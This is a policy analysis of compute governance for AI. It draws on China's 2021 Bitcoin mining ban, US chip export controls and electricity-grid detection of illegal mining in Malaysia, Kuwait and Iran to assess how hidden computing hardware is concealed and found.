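# Evading compute governance: evidence from mining bans and chip smuggling

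## What compute governance requires and what counts as evading it

Compute governance is the control of advanced AI through the hardware that trains and runs it. "Compute" means processing power, or the total number of operations a task takes. A government might require developers to report large training runs or forbid the sale of certain chips to certain buyers. These rules work only if the government can find the hardware and tell who is using it, and anyone who stands to lose from a rule has a reason to make that hard.

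No international agreement yet caps AI training, so there are no violations of one to study. But governments have tried to control computing hardware by banning cryptocurrency mining and restricting exports of AI chips, and people have evaded both controls in many documented cases.

### Why regulate hardware at all

Developers make AI systems out of data, algorithms and compute. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are very hard to control because anyone who obtains one can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre with a large power supply, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them.

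AI chips also come from very few firms. ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

The largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 700,000 "H100-equivalents", the usual unit for adding up different chip models. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. A site that large is too conspicuous to hide, but it is harder to say how small a facility can be and still matter. Sastry and colleagues themselves list evasion and better algorithms among the things that could undermine compute governance.

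Proposals for compute governance lean mostly on three instruments:

- A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies, as it already does under EU and Californian law. Laws usually state it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.
- A registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where.
- Chip tracking follows chips after they leave the factory, through paperwork, inspections or location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its owner declares. The US Congress is negotiating a bill of this kind, the Chip Security Act. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, it would let the Commerce Department choose between on-site audits, location checks and other methods.

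### From chips and days to FLOP

Thresholds count operations, while smugglers and inspectors deal in chips, so it helps to have a conversion. Take an H100 to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, on the 16-bit numbers common in training. No real training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and 40% utilisation is a reasonable assumption. Then 10,000 H100s perform

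10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Other cluster sizes scale in proportion:

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
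| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures are approximate. At 30% utilisation, the 29 days become 39. An H100 runs up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for part of their training, so using them would shorten these times.

The 290 days are close to a practical limit. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and a developer does better to start later. So 10,000 H100s is roughly the smallest cluster on which anyone would choose to attempt 10^26 FLOP, though an evader who can't get more chips might accept the wait.

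A hidden cluster capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run may be more dangerous than a comparison with the largest known run suggests. That run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which would keep 10,000 H100s busy for four years. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP.

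In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, rightly replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. A hidden operator would also need Anthropic's data and algorithms, as well as the chips, to get the same result. These points weaken the concern, but if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, an authority will still have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

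### Three enforcement tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. It splits the authority's work into three tasks.

- Stop new chips escaping control. Every new chip has to go from the factory to a monitored site.
- Find hidden capacity. Some chips were already in private hands when the rules arrived, and the authority has to locate any that their owners did not declare.
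- Prevent misuse at monitored sites. Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing, so inspectors, cameras, power measurements or re-runs of declared work have to establish that.

The tasks depend on one another. If no new chips are diverted, the search for hidden capacity only has to be done once, at the start of an agreement, but if diversion is steady, the search has to continue indefinitely. If the search doesn't find the hidden capacity, even strict supervision of declared sites covers only the compute that people chose to declare.

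Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as thresholds are lowered. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, whereas one with 100 fits in a shipping container. They think lower thresholds will affect the other two tasks much less, because an authority can still track each chip and, in the worst case, halt production or cut the power.

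This is partly why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than look for secret data centres. Another reason they give is distributed training, in which many data centres act as one, so no single site needs to be large.

The optimism about new chips deserves some suspicion because it assumes an ideal system that tracks every chip from fabrication to installation. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether such a system is technically feasible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles. Existing US export controls are much looser. They rely on exporters to watch for warning signs, but an exporter's liability depends on what it knew about the buyer's plans (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

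No one has a full inventory of AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Most of those are probably at ordinary companies that no one has asked about their chips, but a million is enough to fill 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

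### Two precedents

Bitcoin mining is how payments are recorded in Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator. Miners run machines that make repeated guesses. For each guess, a machine combines a batch of recent payments with a trial number, puts the result through a fixed mathematical function called a hash, and checks whether the output falls below a target. The first miner to succeed adds the batch to the shared ledger and collects newly issued bitcoin plus fees. The software resets the target about every two weeks so that someone succeeds roughly every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner's income therefore depends on its share of the total hash rate (the number of guesses per second), and its profit depends heavily on the price of electricity. Serious miners run chips that can only mine, often thousands of them, day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a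 US government count of 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest drawing up to 500 MW.

The US has controlled exports of AI chips to China since 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to require licences for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. BIS said it aimed to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, and repeated this aim when it tightened the rules a year later (BIS, 2023). Since November 2023 the requirement has also covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still does. The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. A worldwide licensing scheme of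 January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into real use. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to US customers. On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for remote access (using chips in another country over a network) at large data centres serving Chinese companies, and added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final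 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Both sets of rules are informative, though neither aimed at safe AI, because in each case an authority tried to control specialised, power-hungry computing hardware and people had a strong financial reason to resist. Evasion also left traces that outsiders can check in court files, electricity data and market prices.

Mining bans and chip export controls provide evidence about different parts of compute governance. Mining bans tested whether a government could find machines already inside its territory, which is the problem of hidden capacity. Export controls have mostly tested whether governments can keep new chips from prohibited buyers. Renting chips abroad comes closest to the problem of misuse at known sites, because the hardware can be where its owner says it is while the user is someone the controls were supposed to exclude.

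### Concealment and avoidance

People get around a control either by breaking it in secret or by changing what they do so that it does not apply. Traders break it in secret when they send chips to China under a false label or buy them through a front company (a firm that poses as the real buyer), as do miners who hide a site from an authority entitled to know about it. Miners who ship their machines to a country where mining is legal break no rule, nor do chip designers who build a product slightly below the legal limit.

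Nvidia has more than once lawfully designed chips to fall within US export limits. After BIS restricted its A100 and H100, the company designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to satisfy the rule. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS closed that gap in 2023 with a different performance test, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The Congressional Research Service describes other lawful routes. In November 2020 Huawei, then under US restrictions, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium, and Honor could buy US technology again.

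Concealment and avoidance require different remedies. More inspectors and better detection help against concealment, but avoidance is not an offence, so only a change in the rule will help. Figures for "evasion" that combine the two can therefore make enforcement look incompetent when the rule was narrow, or make the rule look sound when enforcement was weak.

What counts as evasion can change, and people sometimes disagree about what counted in the past. In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that guidance, a Chinese company could for years rent chips abroad that it could not have imported. When BIS (2026) announced its new rule, it said the purpose was to stop buyers from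 circumventing existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable".

Dividing one training run among several cloud providers, each below the reporting threshold, is another awkward case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way money launderers break up deposits. US law makes splitting deposits an offence in itself, but the legal status of a split training run depends on whether the rule adds the pieces together. The November 2026 rule does so for data centres that work as a linked whole. Its limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, which gives about 16,000 for an H100.

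Evaders also differ in their incentives and powers. Private smugglers want a profit on each shipment, and they depend on banks, freight companies and suppliers who keep records. An established firm has licences and a reputation to lose, so it will usually prefer lawful avoidance to crime. A state can refuse inspectors entry, close its airspace and keep its electricity data secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS already has trouble inspecting licensed users in China, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the main cheats on an AI treaty would be well-resourced governments.

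Almost all the public evidence, however, concerns private people and companies. A determined state could presumably evade controls at least as well as they can, so the cases where they were caught are much weaker evidence about states than the cases where they succeeded.

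## China's 2021 mining ban: moving abroad and returning in secret

In early 2021 China had close to half of the world's Bitcoin hash rate, more than any other country. Its government then shut the industry down within a few months. Miners moved many of their machines abroad and secretly restarted others in China, and in 2026 the country still ranks third in Bitcoin mining.

### The orders of May to September 2021

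On 21 May 2021 a financial-stability committee under the State Council, China's cabinet, said it would crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading, and left the provinces to work out how. Within about a month Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan, where cheap power had attracted most of the mines, all moved to close them. Sichuan gave 26 sites two days to close. Fred Thiel, head of the American mining company Marathon Digital, told The Information at the time that Chinese miners were selling their machines second-hand or moving them to places like Kazakhstan.

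The formal national rules came on 24 September, after most large mines had stopped. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published a notice that prohibited new mining projects and denied them electricity, citing energy saving and carbon emissions. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice also made the ban on new mines a criterion for judging how well governments saved energy, which gave officials a career reason to enforce it. On the same day, the central bank and nine other departments declared all business involving virtual currencies illegal, as Xinhua's *China to tighten rules on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021) reported.

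Closing the mines in China, then the largest mining country, set the Bitcoin network back by about seven months. The setback shows in the network's total hash rate, which anyone can estimate from how quickly miners complete new batches of payments. The standard account, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), puts the low at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on 27 June 2021, where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. The total was back at 194 EH/s by 21 December, close to its level before the ban, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

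### Where the machines went

Bitcoin's design speeds up this kind of recovery. Miners were then sharing 900 new bitcoins a day, as Thiel pointed out, so if half the world's machines shut down, each remaining machine would soon earn about twice as much. A ban in one country therefore makes mining more profitable everywhere else, which gives owners of idle machines a strong reason to ship them abroad.

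By October 2021 the United States was in first place, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia, as Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported for the Cambridge centre. The centre's figures for the following January look like this (the EH/s values marked "about" follow from its percentages):

| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 EH/s (35.4%) | 71.0 EH/s (37.8%) |
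| China | 0 | about 40 EH/s (21.1%) |
| Kazakhstan | about 22 EH/s (18.1%) | 24.8 EH/s (13.2%) |
| Canada | 11.5 EH/s (9.6%) | 12.2 EH/s (6.5%) |
| Russia | 13.6 EH/s (11.2%) | 8.7 EH/s (4.7%) |

Only part of the American growth came from machines moved out of China. The US share had already doubled in the first half of 2021, from 10.6% to 21.8%, and some of the later increase came from new equipment. Nearby cheap power also doesn't fully explain where the machines went. Russia borders China and has plenty of energy, but its hash rate fell, perhaps because its central bank was lobbying to outlaw mining.

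Kazakhstan took in many machines quickly, and its grid could not supply enough power for them. Mining there peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power outages then forced miners to suspend work, as did a week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. Chinese miners who had rushed in after May 2021 saw their agreed electricity prices change overnight with the new policy, according to FintecDaily's *从中国矿场到全球棋盘* (2026), a report on a Hong Kong conference of mining veterans.

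Kazakhstan has kept tightening its mining rules since then. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts the country's hashrate at about 15 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, under 2% of the network and outside the top ten for the first time in years. He attributes the decline to electricity rationing, compulsory sales of mined coins through the country's financial centre, and action against illegal operators. The government recently signed a decree that offers miners tax exemptions, so the policy may be about to loosen again.

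China's ban also led to smaller restrictions in more distant countries that had not had the problem before. Ethiopia attracted miners with hydropower from its new dam on the Nile, though one investor told the Hong Kong conference that the power supply there had once dropped suddenly to about 23% of normal, with the machines stuck inside the country. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025, and Norway turned against new mining sites the same year.

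Whether the ban failed depends on what it was for. China wanted to free up electricity and cut its own emissions, and moving mining machines to Texas served both aims. The world as a whole may have been worse off. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research by de Vries and colleagues which found that the ban increased Bitcoin's environmental footprint. A limit on dangerous AI training would have to be judged by its global effect, so moving chips out of one country would achieve little if they could do the same work in another.

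### The covert return

In the Cambridge data, Chinese mining drops to zero in July and August 2021. It reappears in September, the month Beijing published its national ban, at 30.5 EH/s. That was 22% of the world total, the second-largest share of any country.

The centre took this as strong evidence of underground mining. It said miners hid mainly by using electricity that did not come through the public grid and by spreading their machines over many small sites. An employee of a Chinese firm that repairs mining machines told Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, that most of its customers were still in China. Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿*, an article on a state-run news site, describes mines that posed as cloud-computing businesses or data centres to escape supervision.

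Authorities looked for hidden mines mainly through unusual electricity use and network traffic. Miners usually join a mining pool, a service that combines its members' guesses and divides the income, so their machines have to stay in contact with the pool's servers. An authority that knows the servers' addresses can look for connections to them. Jiangsu province traced 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, according to Huanqiu. Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects, and Yunnan cracked down on small hydroelectric plants that were supplying mines illegally.

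The network method produces false alarms, though. Peking University (2021) told its departments in November that a higher authority had reported mining on some of its computers. The university checked and found that most of the machines were infected with malware that mined for somebody else. A count like Jiangsu's 4,502 addresses therefore can't be read as a count of mines, or even of people who knew they were mining.

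Shanghai tried self-declaration as well. In June 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) instructed every data-centre operator in the city to inspect its own sites, including what its customers were running, and to return a stamped pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. The measure is easy to administer and probably useful against operators who are careless about what their customers run, but it does nothing about sites the city doesn't know exist.

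### Was it ever zero?

The total hash rate is hard to fake, but estimates of each country's share rest on much weaker evidence. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few cooperating pools use their members' internet addresses to work out what share of their hash rate comes from each country, then send the centre those shares but not the addresses. The centre combines the pools' figures and assumes that the rest of the world's miners have the same distribution.

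The pools in the sample have covered only 32–38% of the world's hash rate, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China, so they may have had more Chinese members than other pools. Internet addresses can also mislead, because a miner who connects through a proxy or a virtual private network (an intermediary server somewhere else) appears to be wherever that server is. Bitcoin Magazine adds that the pools report their own data and could lie.

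Proxies have left traces in the data. The centre's January 2022 figures give Germany 3.1% of world mining and Ireland 2.0%, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country. Together these shares amount to about 9 EH/s of mining that almost certainly took place elsewhere. Before the ban, one pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang province, so the centre redistributed the excess among the other Chinese provinces in that pool's data.

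The centre itself doubts that the September rebound happened as recorded, because nobody can find or build hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in a month. It thinks many Chinese miners kept mining throughout, hid their location behind foreign proxies at the height of the crackdown, and later felt safe enough to use servers inside China again. They had a reason to switch back, since a distant server adds delay and a miner whose successful guess arrives late can lose the reward.

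The centre's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Its percentages imply that the whole network ran at about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September, a rise of 16 EH/s. Reported Chinese mining rose by 30 EH/s over the same month, so mining credited to all other countries combined must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. Real closures abroad on that scale are hard to believe, because Kazakhstan was still growing and high rewards gave miners everywhere a reason to expand. It is more likely that nearly half of the Chinese "return" was mining already taking place in China that had been credited to other countries, and that China still had about a tenth of the world's mining in August, when the data showed none.

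That calculation inherits the flaws of the sample, so it is only indicative. But the fall was real, because proxies cannot lower the world total, which fell by more than half. The orders of May and June switched off a very large number of machines in a few weeks. The data could not show Beijing, or anyone else, how many machines in China were still running, and they were least reliable just after the ban, when the answer mattered most. Regulators whose registry or monitoring system relies on signals from the people they regulate should expect those signals to be least reliable just after a new prohibition.

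### From 14% to 12%

More recent estimates use other evidence as well. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, combines pool data with records of trade in mining machines and the spread of its firmware, the software that runs them (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% of the network, or about 145 EH/s, in the last quarter of 2025. The analysis firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%.

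Sales of mining machines provide evidence that doesn't depend on internet addresses. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Canaan, one of the largest makers, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A Chinese customer might install the machines in Ethiopia, so the sales don't prove that the mining happened in China. But in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), several people in the supply chain said that brokers were shipping large batches to Xinjiang, in north-west China. Together, pool data, sales and industry gossip are enough to conclude that large-scale mining had returned to China, though its exact share is uncertain.

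Reports of a shutdown in December 2025 showed how hard it still is to measure a crackdown. Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan, posted that the Bitcoin network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that China had shut down at least 400,000 machines. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, cited industry sources who supported the figure. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) then examined reports from individual pools and found the steepest falls at two that mainly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use. Nearly all the pools recovered within days, but one of Chinese origin stayed about 20 EH/s down.

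So the lasting loss was probably closer to 20 EH/s than to 100. TheEnergyMag also allows that some miners in Xinjiang may have switched off during inspections and restarted afterwards. In pool data, this would look the same as miners in Texas shutting down because of bad weather. Litecoin, a smaller currency whose miners use different machines, lost about a fifth of its hash rate at the same time and did not recover quickly, which suggests that the inspections did reach some sites.

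The rules have since tightened a little. On 6 February 2026, eight Chinese agencies replaced the central bank's 2021 notice on trading with a new one. *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new notice mostly repeats the existing policy on mining, which requires provinces to find and close existing mines and allow no new ones. MEXC's English translation, *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026), includes a clause that strictly prohibits makers of mining machines from selling them in China. If officials enforce it, that clause may matter more than further raids because it applies to a few known manufacturers rather than many unknown sites.

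By the third quarter of 2026, Chinese mining had fallen to about 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the network. Philpot attributes the decline to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the whole industry was shrinking because the price of bitcoin had halved since October 2025. If Chinese mining had shrunk at the same rate as the rest of the network since late 2025, it would have been at about 133 EH/s. The weak market would therefore account for about 12 EH/s of the decline and enforcement for about 18 EH/s, or perhaps less if Chinese miners run older machines than miners elsewhere.

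### Surplus power and local interests

All of this mining is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Harper's figures imply about 13 megawatts for each exahash per second, so 145 EH/s would need around 1.9 gigawatts, well above the capacity of the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI. Even spread over hundreds of sites, mining on that scale would involve a lot of electricity, heat and freight. Either Chinese officials were very bad at detecting it, or some of them made little effort to look.

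Officials may have had good reasons not to look for mines. A power station in a remote region often produces more than it can sell, and a mine will buy the surplus on site at any hour. The sales earn money for the station's owner, which in China is often a public body. The small hydroelectric plants in Yunnan fit this pattern. Some officials had a more direct interest. In March 2022 China's anti-corruption watchdog warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine, Forkast reported. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that the NDRC had announced a few months earlier that it would concentrate on industrial-scale mines and on state-owned bodies that mined. It probably would not have singled out state-owned bodies if none of them were involved.

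TheEnergyMag reports that authorities in Xinjiang had an informal bargain with miners, tolerating mining in remote areas as long as operators kept quiet, and that the December inspections may have started because some operators boasted on social media. Venezuela is a more extreme case. It reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its hash rate rose, and an analyst cited by Philpot thinks the state itself owns most of the mining there and runs it on power that the grid can't use.

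This evidence is suggestive, but it comes largely from the trade press and anonymous sources, and no one has measured how much Chinese mining had official protection. Bitcoin's price, which reached about $126,000 in October 2025, would have tempted people to take risks even where the authorities were strict. Local governments' interest in mining also can't explain the summer of 2021, when the same provinces closed their mines within weeks because Beijing was paying attention. Most plausibly, provinces could close large mines whenever they had to, but those with power to spare lost interest in enforcing the ban once the pressure eased. The authorities may really not have known about small sites with their own electricity.

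Better detection would help with those small sites, but it would do little where a power company or county government already knows about the mining. In those cases, a central authority needs inspectors who don't answer to the people profiting from the surplus electricity. The 2026 notice instead makes each provincial government fully responsible for mining within its borders.

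## Mining restrictions policed through the electricity grid

Some Chinese power stations profited from illegal mining because miners bought electricity that nobody else wanted. Power companies in Malaysia, Kuwait, Iran and Russia have mostly lost money on illegal miners, who steal electricity or buy it at subsidised prices. These companies had good reason to look for the mines, so their searches show how much an authority can find through the grid when the grid's operator wants to help.

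The four countries forbid different things. Malaysian police pursue the theft of electricity, not mining itself. Kuwait has no law specifically on mining, but its government treats mining as illegal. Iran requires miners to have a licence. Russia keeps a register of miners and has banned mining in a growing number of regions.

### Comparing power sent with power billed

A utility sends power from a substation to a neighbourhood along a feeder line. It can measure how much energy enters the line and add up how much the customers' meters recorded. Wires and transformers always turn some energy into heat, so the first figure should be slightly larger. A mine that bypasses its meter makes the gap much wider. The search then goes roughly like this:

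1. Compare energy sent with energy billed on each feeder line, and pick out the lines where an unusual share is missing.
2. Check how the load on those lines changes over the day. Households use far less power before dawn than in the evening, whereas mining machines draw the same amount at all hours.
3. Take readings further down the line until only a few buildings remain, then inspect them. A mine gives off a lot of heat and needs noisy fans, so a thermal camera or a tired neighbour may help to pick the right one.

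Suppose a feeder line serves 1,000 households and someone on it secretly runs 100 mining machines. An Iranian official quoted in Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) equates a million kilowatt-hours (kWh) with the annual use of 440 households, which is an average of 0.26 kW each. The 1,000 households therefore draw 260 kW on average. At 3.5 kW each, the top of the official's range for newer models, the machines draw 350 kW, more than all the households together. If the line normally loses 8% of its energy as heat, a 30-day month looks like this:

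| Situation | Energy sent | Energy billed | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 households, no mine | 203 MWh | 187 MWh | 8% |
| 100 machines bypassing the meter | 477 MWh | 187 MWh | 61% |
| 10 machines bypassing the meter | 231 MWh | 187 MWh | 19% |
| 100 machines on an honest meter | 477 MWh | 439 MWh | 8% |
| 100 machines bypassing the meter among 20,000 households | 4,343 MWh | 3,744 MWh | 14% |

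A 61% gap is too large for old wiring to explain. The mine would also flatten the daily pattern of demand. If the households use 120 kW before dawn and 500 kW in the evening, their lowest load is about a quarter of their highest. Adding the mine raises these loads to 470 kW and 850 kW, so the lowest is more than half the highest.

A mine is harder to detect if it is small or if the utility measures power too far upstream. A 14% gap between power supplied and power billed across 20,000 households could come from faulty meters or from many households each stealing a little. The method therefore needs meters close to the customers.

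Gaps as large as the one in the example do occur. Engineers in Makhachkala, the capital of Dagestan in southern Russia, traced losses of about 70% on an overloaded line to a mining farm, according to ForkLog's *Illegal Mining Farm Overloads Power Grid in Makhachkala*. But searches are often less systematic than the three steps suggest. Alekseev (2026), in *Майнинг в тени*, a report for the trade publication ComNews, explains that Russian utilities usually find a farm after the load on a line jumps or residents complain about power cuts. This takes from a few weeks to a few months.

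### Malaysia

Malaysia has published the most complete figures. The energy ministry told Parliament that miners stole electricity at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, costing the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion (Eng, 2025, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*). The utility now monitors consumption with smart meters (The Block, 2025, *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining*). It also keeps a database of suspect premises and their owners and tenants, which should help it identify the same people if they rent another shop.

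The loss figure is probably an underestimate. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, pointed out in Deutsche Welle's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025) that it covers only premises that were found and inspected.

Malaysian police seized 75,578 mining machines in 3,049 raids up to May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the deputy home minister's totals, including 629 arrests. Police therefore seized about 25 machines per raid and made about one arrest for every five raids.

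These totals allow a rough estimate of the share of illegal mining that the raids removed. If a stolen kWh is worth 0.40 ringgit, which is close to Malaysia's average tariff for most of the period, the losses amount to 11.4 billion kWh. Spread over five years and eight months, that is a constant 230 MW, enough to run about 66,000 machines of 3.5 kW each. Police seized about 17,000 machines a year, which is perhaps a quarter of the machines implied by the known losses and a smaller share of all illegal machines.

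Miners could replace losses on that scale, and some evidently did. In July 2026 police seized 62 machines from two operations in Bandar Seri Iskandar, a town in Perak state (The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026)). In November they seized another 48 in the same town (Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*).

A case in the southern state of Johor shows why people keep mining on stolen power. Police arrested three men there in July 2026 on suspicion of running 71 mining machines on stolen electricity. The machines had been running day and night for about a month, according to Deutsche Welle's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026), and had reportedly earned between S$25,200 and S$31,500 (The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026)). At 3.5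 kW per machine and 0.40 ringgit per kWh, paying for the electricity would have cost roughly S$22,500, most of that income. Stealing it made the mining worthwhile but also exposed the operation to the utility.

The Straits Times also reported a fine of S$36,000 for another Malaysian who stole power to mine. An operation like the one in Johor would earn that much in five or six weeks. The comparison is rough because the two operations may have differed in size, and an owner who is raided also loses the machines. Still, if a mine can run for several months before anyone notices it, its owner can treat a fine of that size as a business expense.

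### Kuwait

Kuwait is a rare case in which electricity load was measured before and after a crackdown on mining. In late April 2025, during a power crisis, the authorities raided homes in Al-Wafrah, in Kuwait's far south. According to Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), the electricity ministry had said that about 100 homes there were used for mining and that some consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) reported that the load on the area's main transformer stations then fell from 85 MW to 36 MW, even though the weather was getting hotter.

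That is a fall of 58%, most of which is hard to explain without mining. The details are less consistent. A drop of 49 MW across 100 homes is 490 kW per home, or 140 machines in each. If that was 20 times normal use, an ordinary home would draw about 25 kW around the clock, which is a lot even with Kuwaiti air conditioning. More than 100 homes were probably mining, and some owners may have switched off their machines when they heard about the raids.

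The fall also casts doubt on estimates that rely on internet addresses. Cambridge researchers put Kuwait's share of world Bitcoin mining at just 0.05% in 2022. Given the size of the network that January, this was less than 0.1 EH/s, which would need under 10 MW even with old machines. Power demand in Al-Wafrah alone fell by five times as much three years later. Either mining in Kuwait grew very quickly, or the Cambridge data missed much of it.

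The raids seem to have removed most of the mining in one district, at least for a while. The ministry's figures cover only a few days in spring, so they can't show whether the miners stayed away or set up somewhere else. The ministry's forecast of 15 million dinars (about $49 million) in annual savings assumes the load stays down all year.

### Iran

According to JCFA, an Israeli think tank, Iran charges licensed miners an electricity tariff pegged to export prices, while illegal operations pay a fraction of that by using household, agricultural or industrial connections. Few miners wanted a licence on those terms. When the government temporarily banned mining in May 2021 because of blackouts, about 85% of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). The 50 licensed centres used 209 MW, so if the 85% refers to power, unlicensed miners were using nearly 1,200 MW.

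Iran enlisted spies to find mining machines in places from homes to mosques. The grid company, Tavanir, later opened a reporting line and offered rewards of up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300). Investigators also treat electricity use and surveillance cameras at seemingly empty buildings as possible signs of mining.

Iran International reported that the authorities had seized more than 250,000 illegal machines by July 2025, but Tavanir estimated that those still running used nearly 2,000 MW. It based this partly on what happened when Iran shut down the internet in June 2025, during the conflict with Israel. National power use fell by 2,400 MW, which Tavanir attributed to more than 900,000 illegal machines losing their connection.

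That figure is plausible but probably too high. It implies 2.7 kW per machine, so the number of machines may just be the fall in load divided by a typical machine's consumption. War and the loss of the internet would also have cut load by closing offices and workshops unconnected with mining. Another official, quoted by the Iranian news agency WANA, gave a national total of only 427,000 machines and 1,400 MW.

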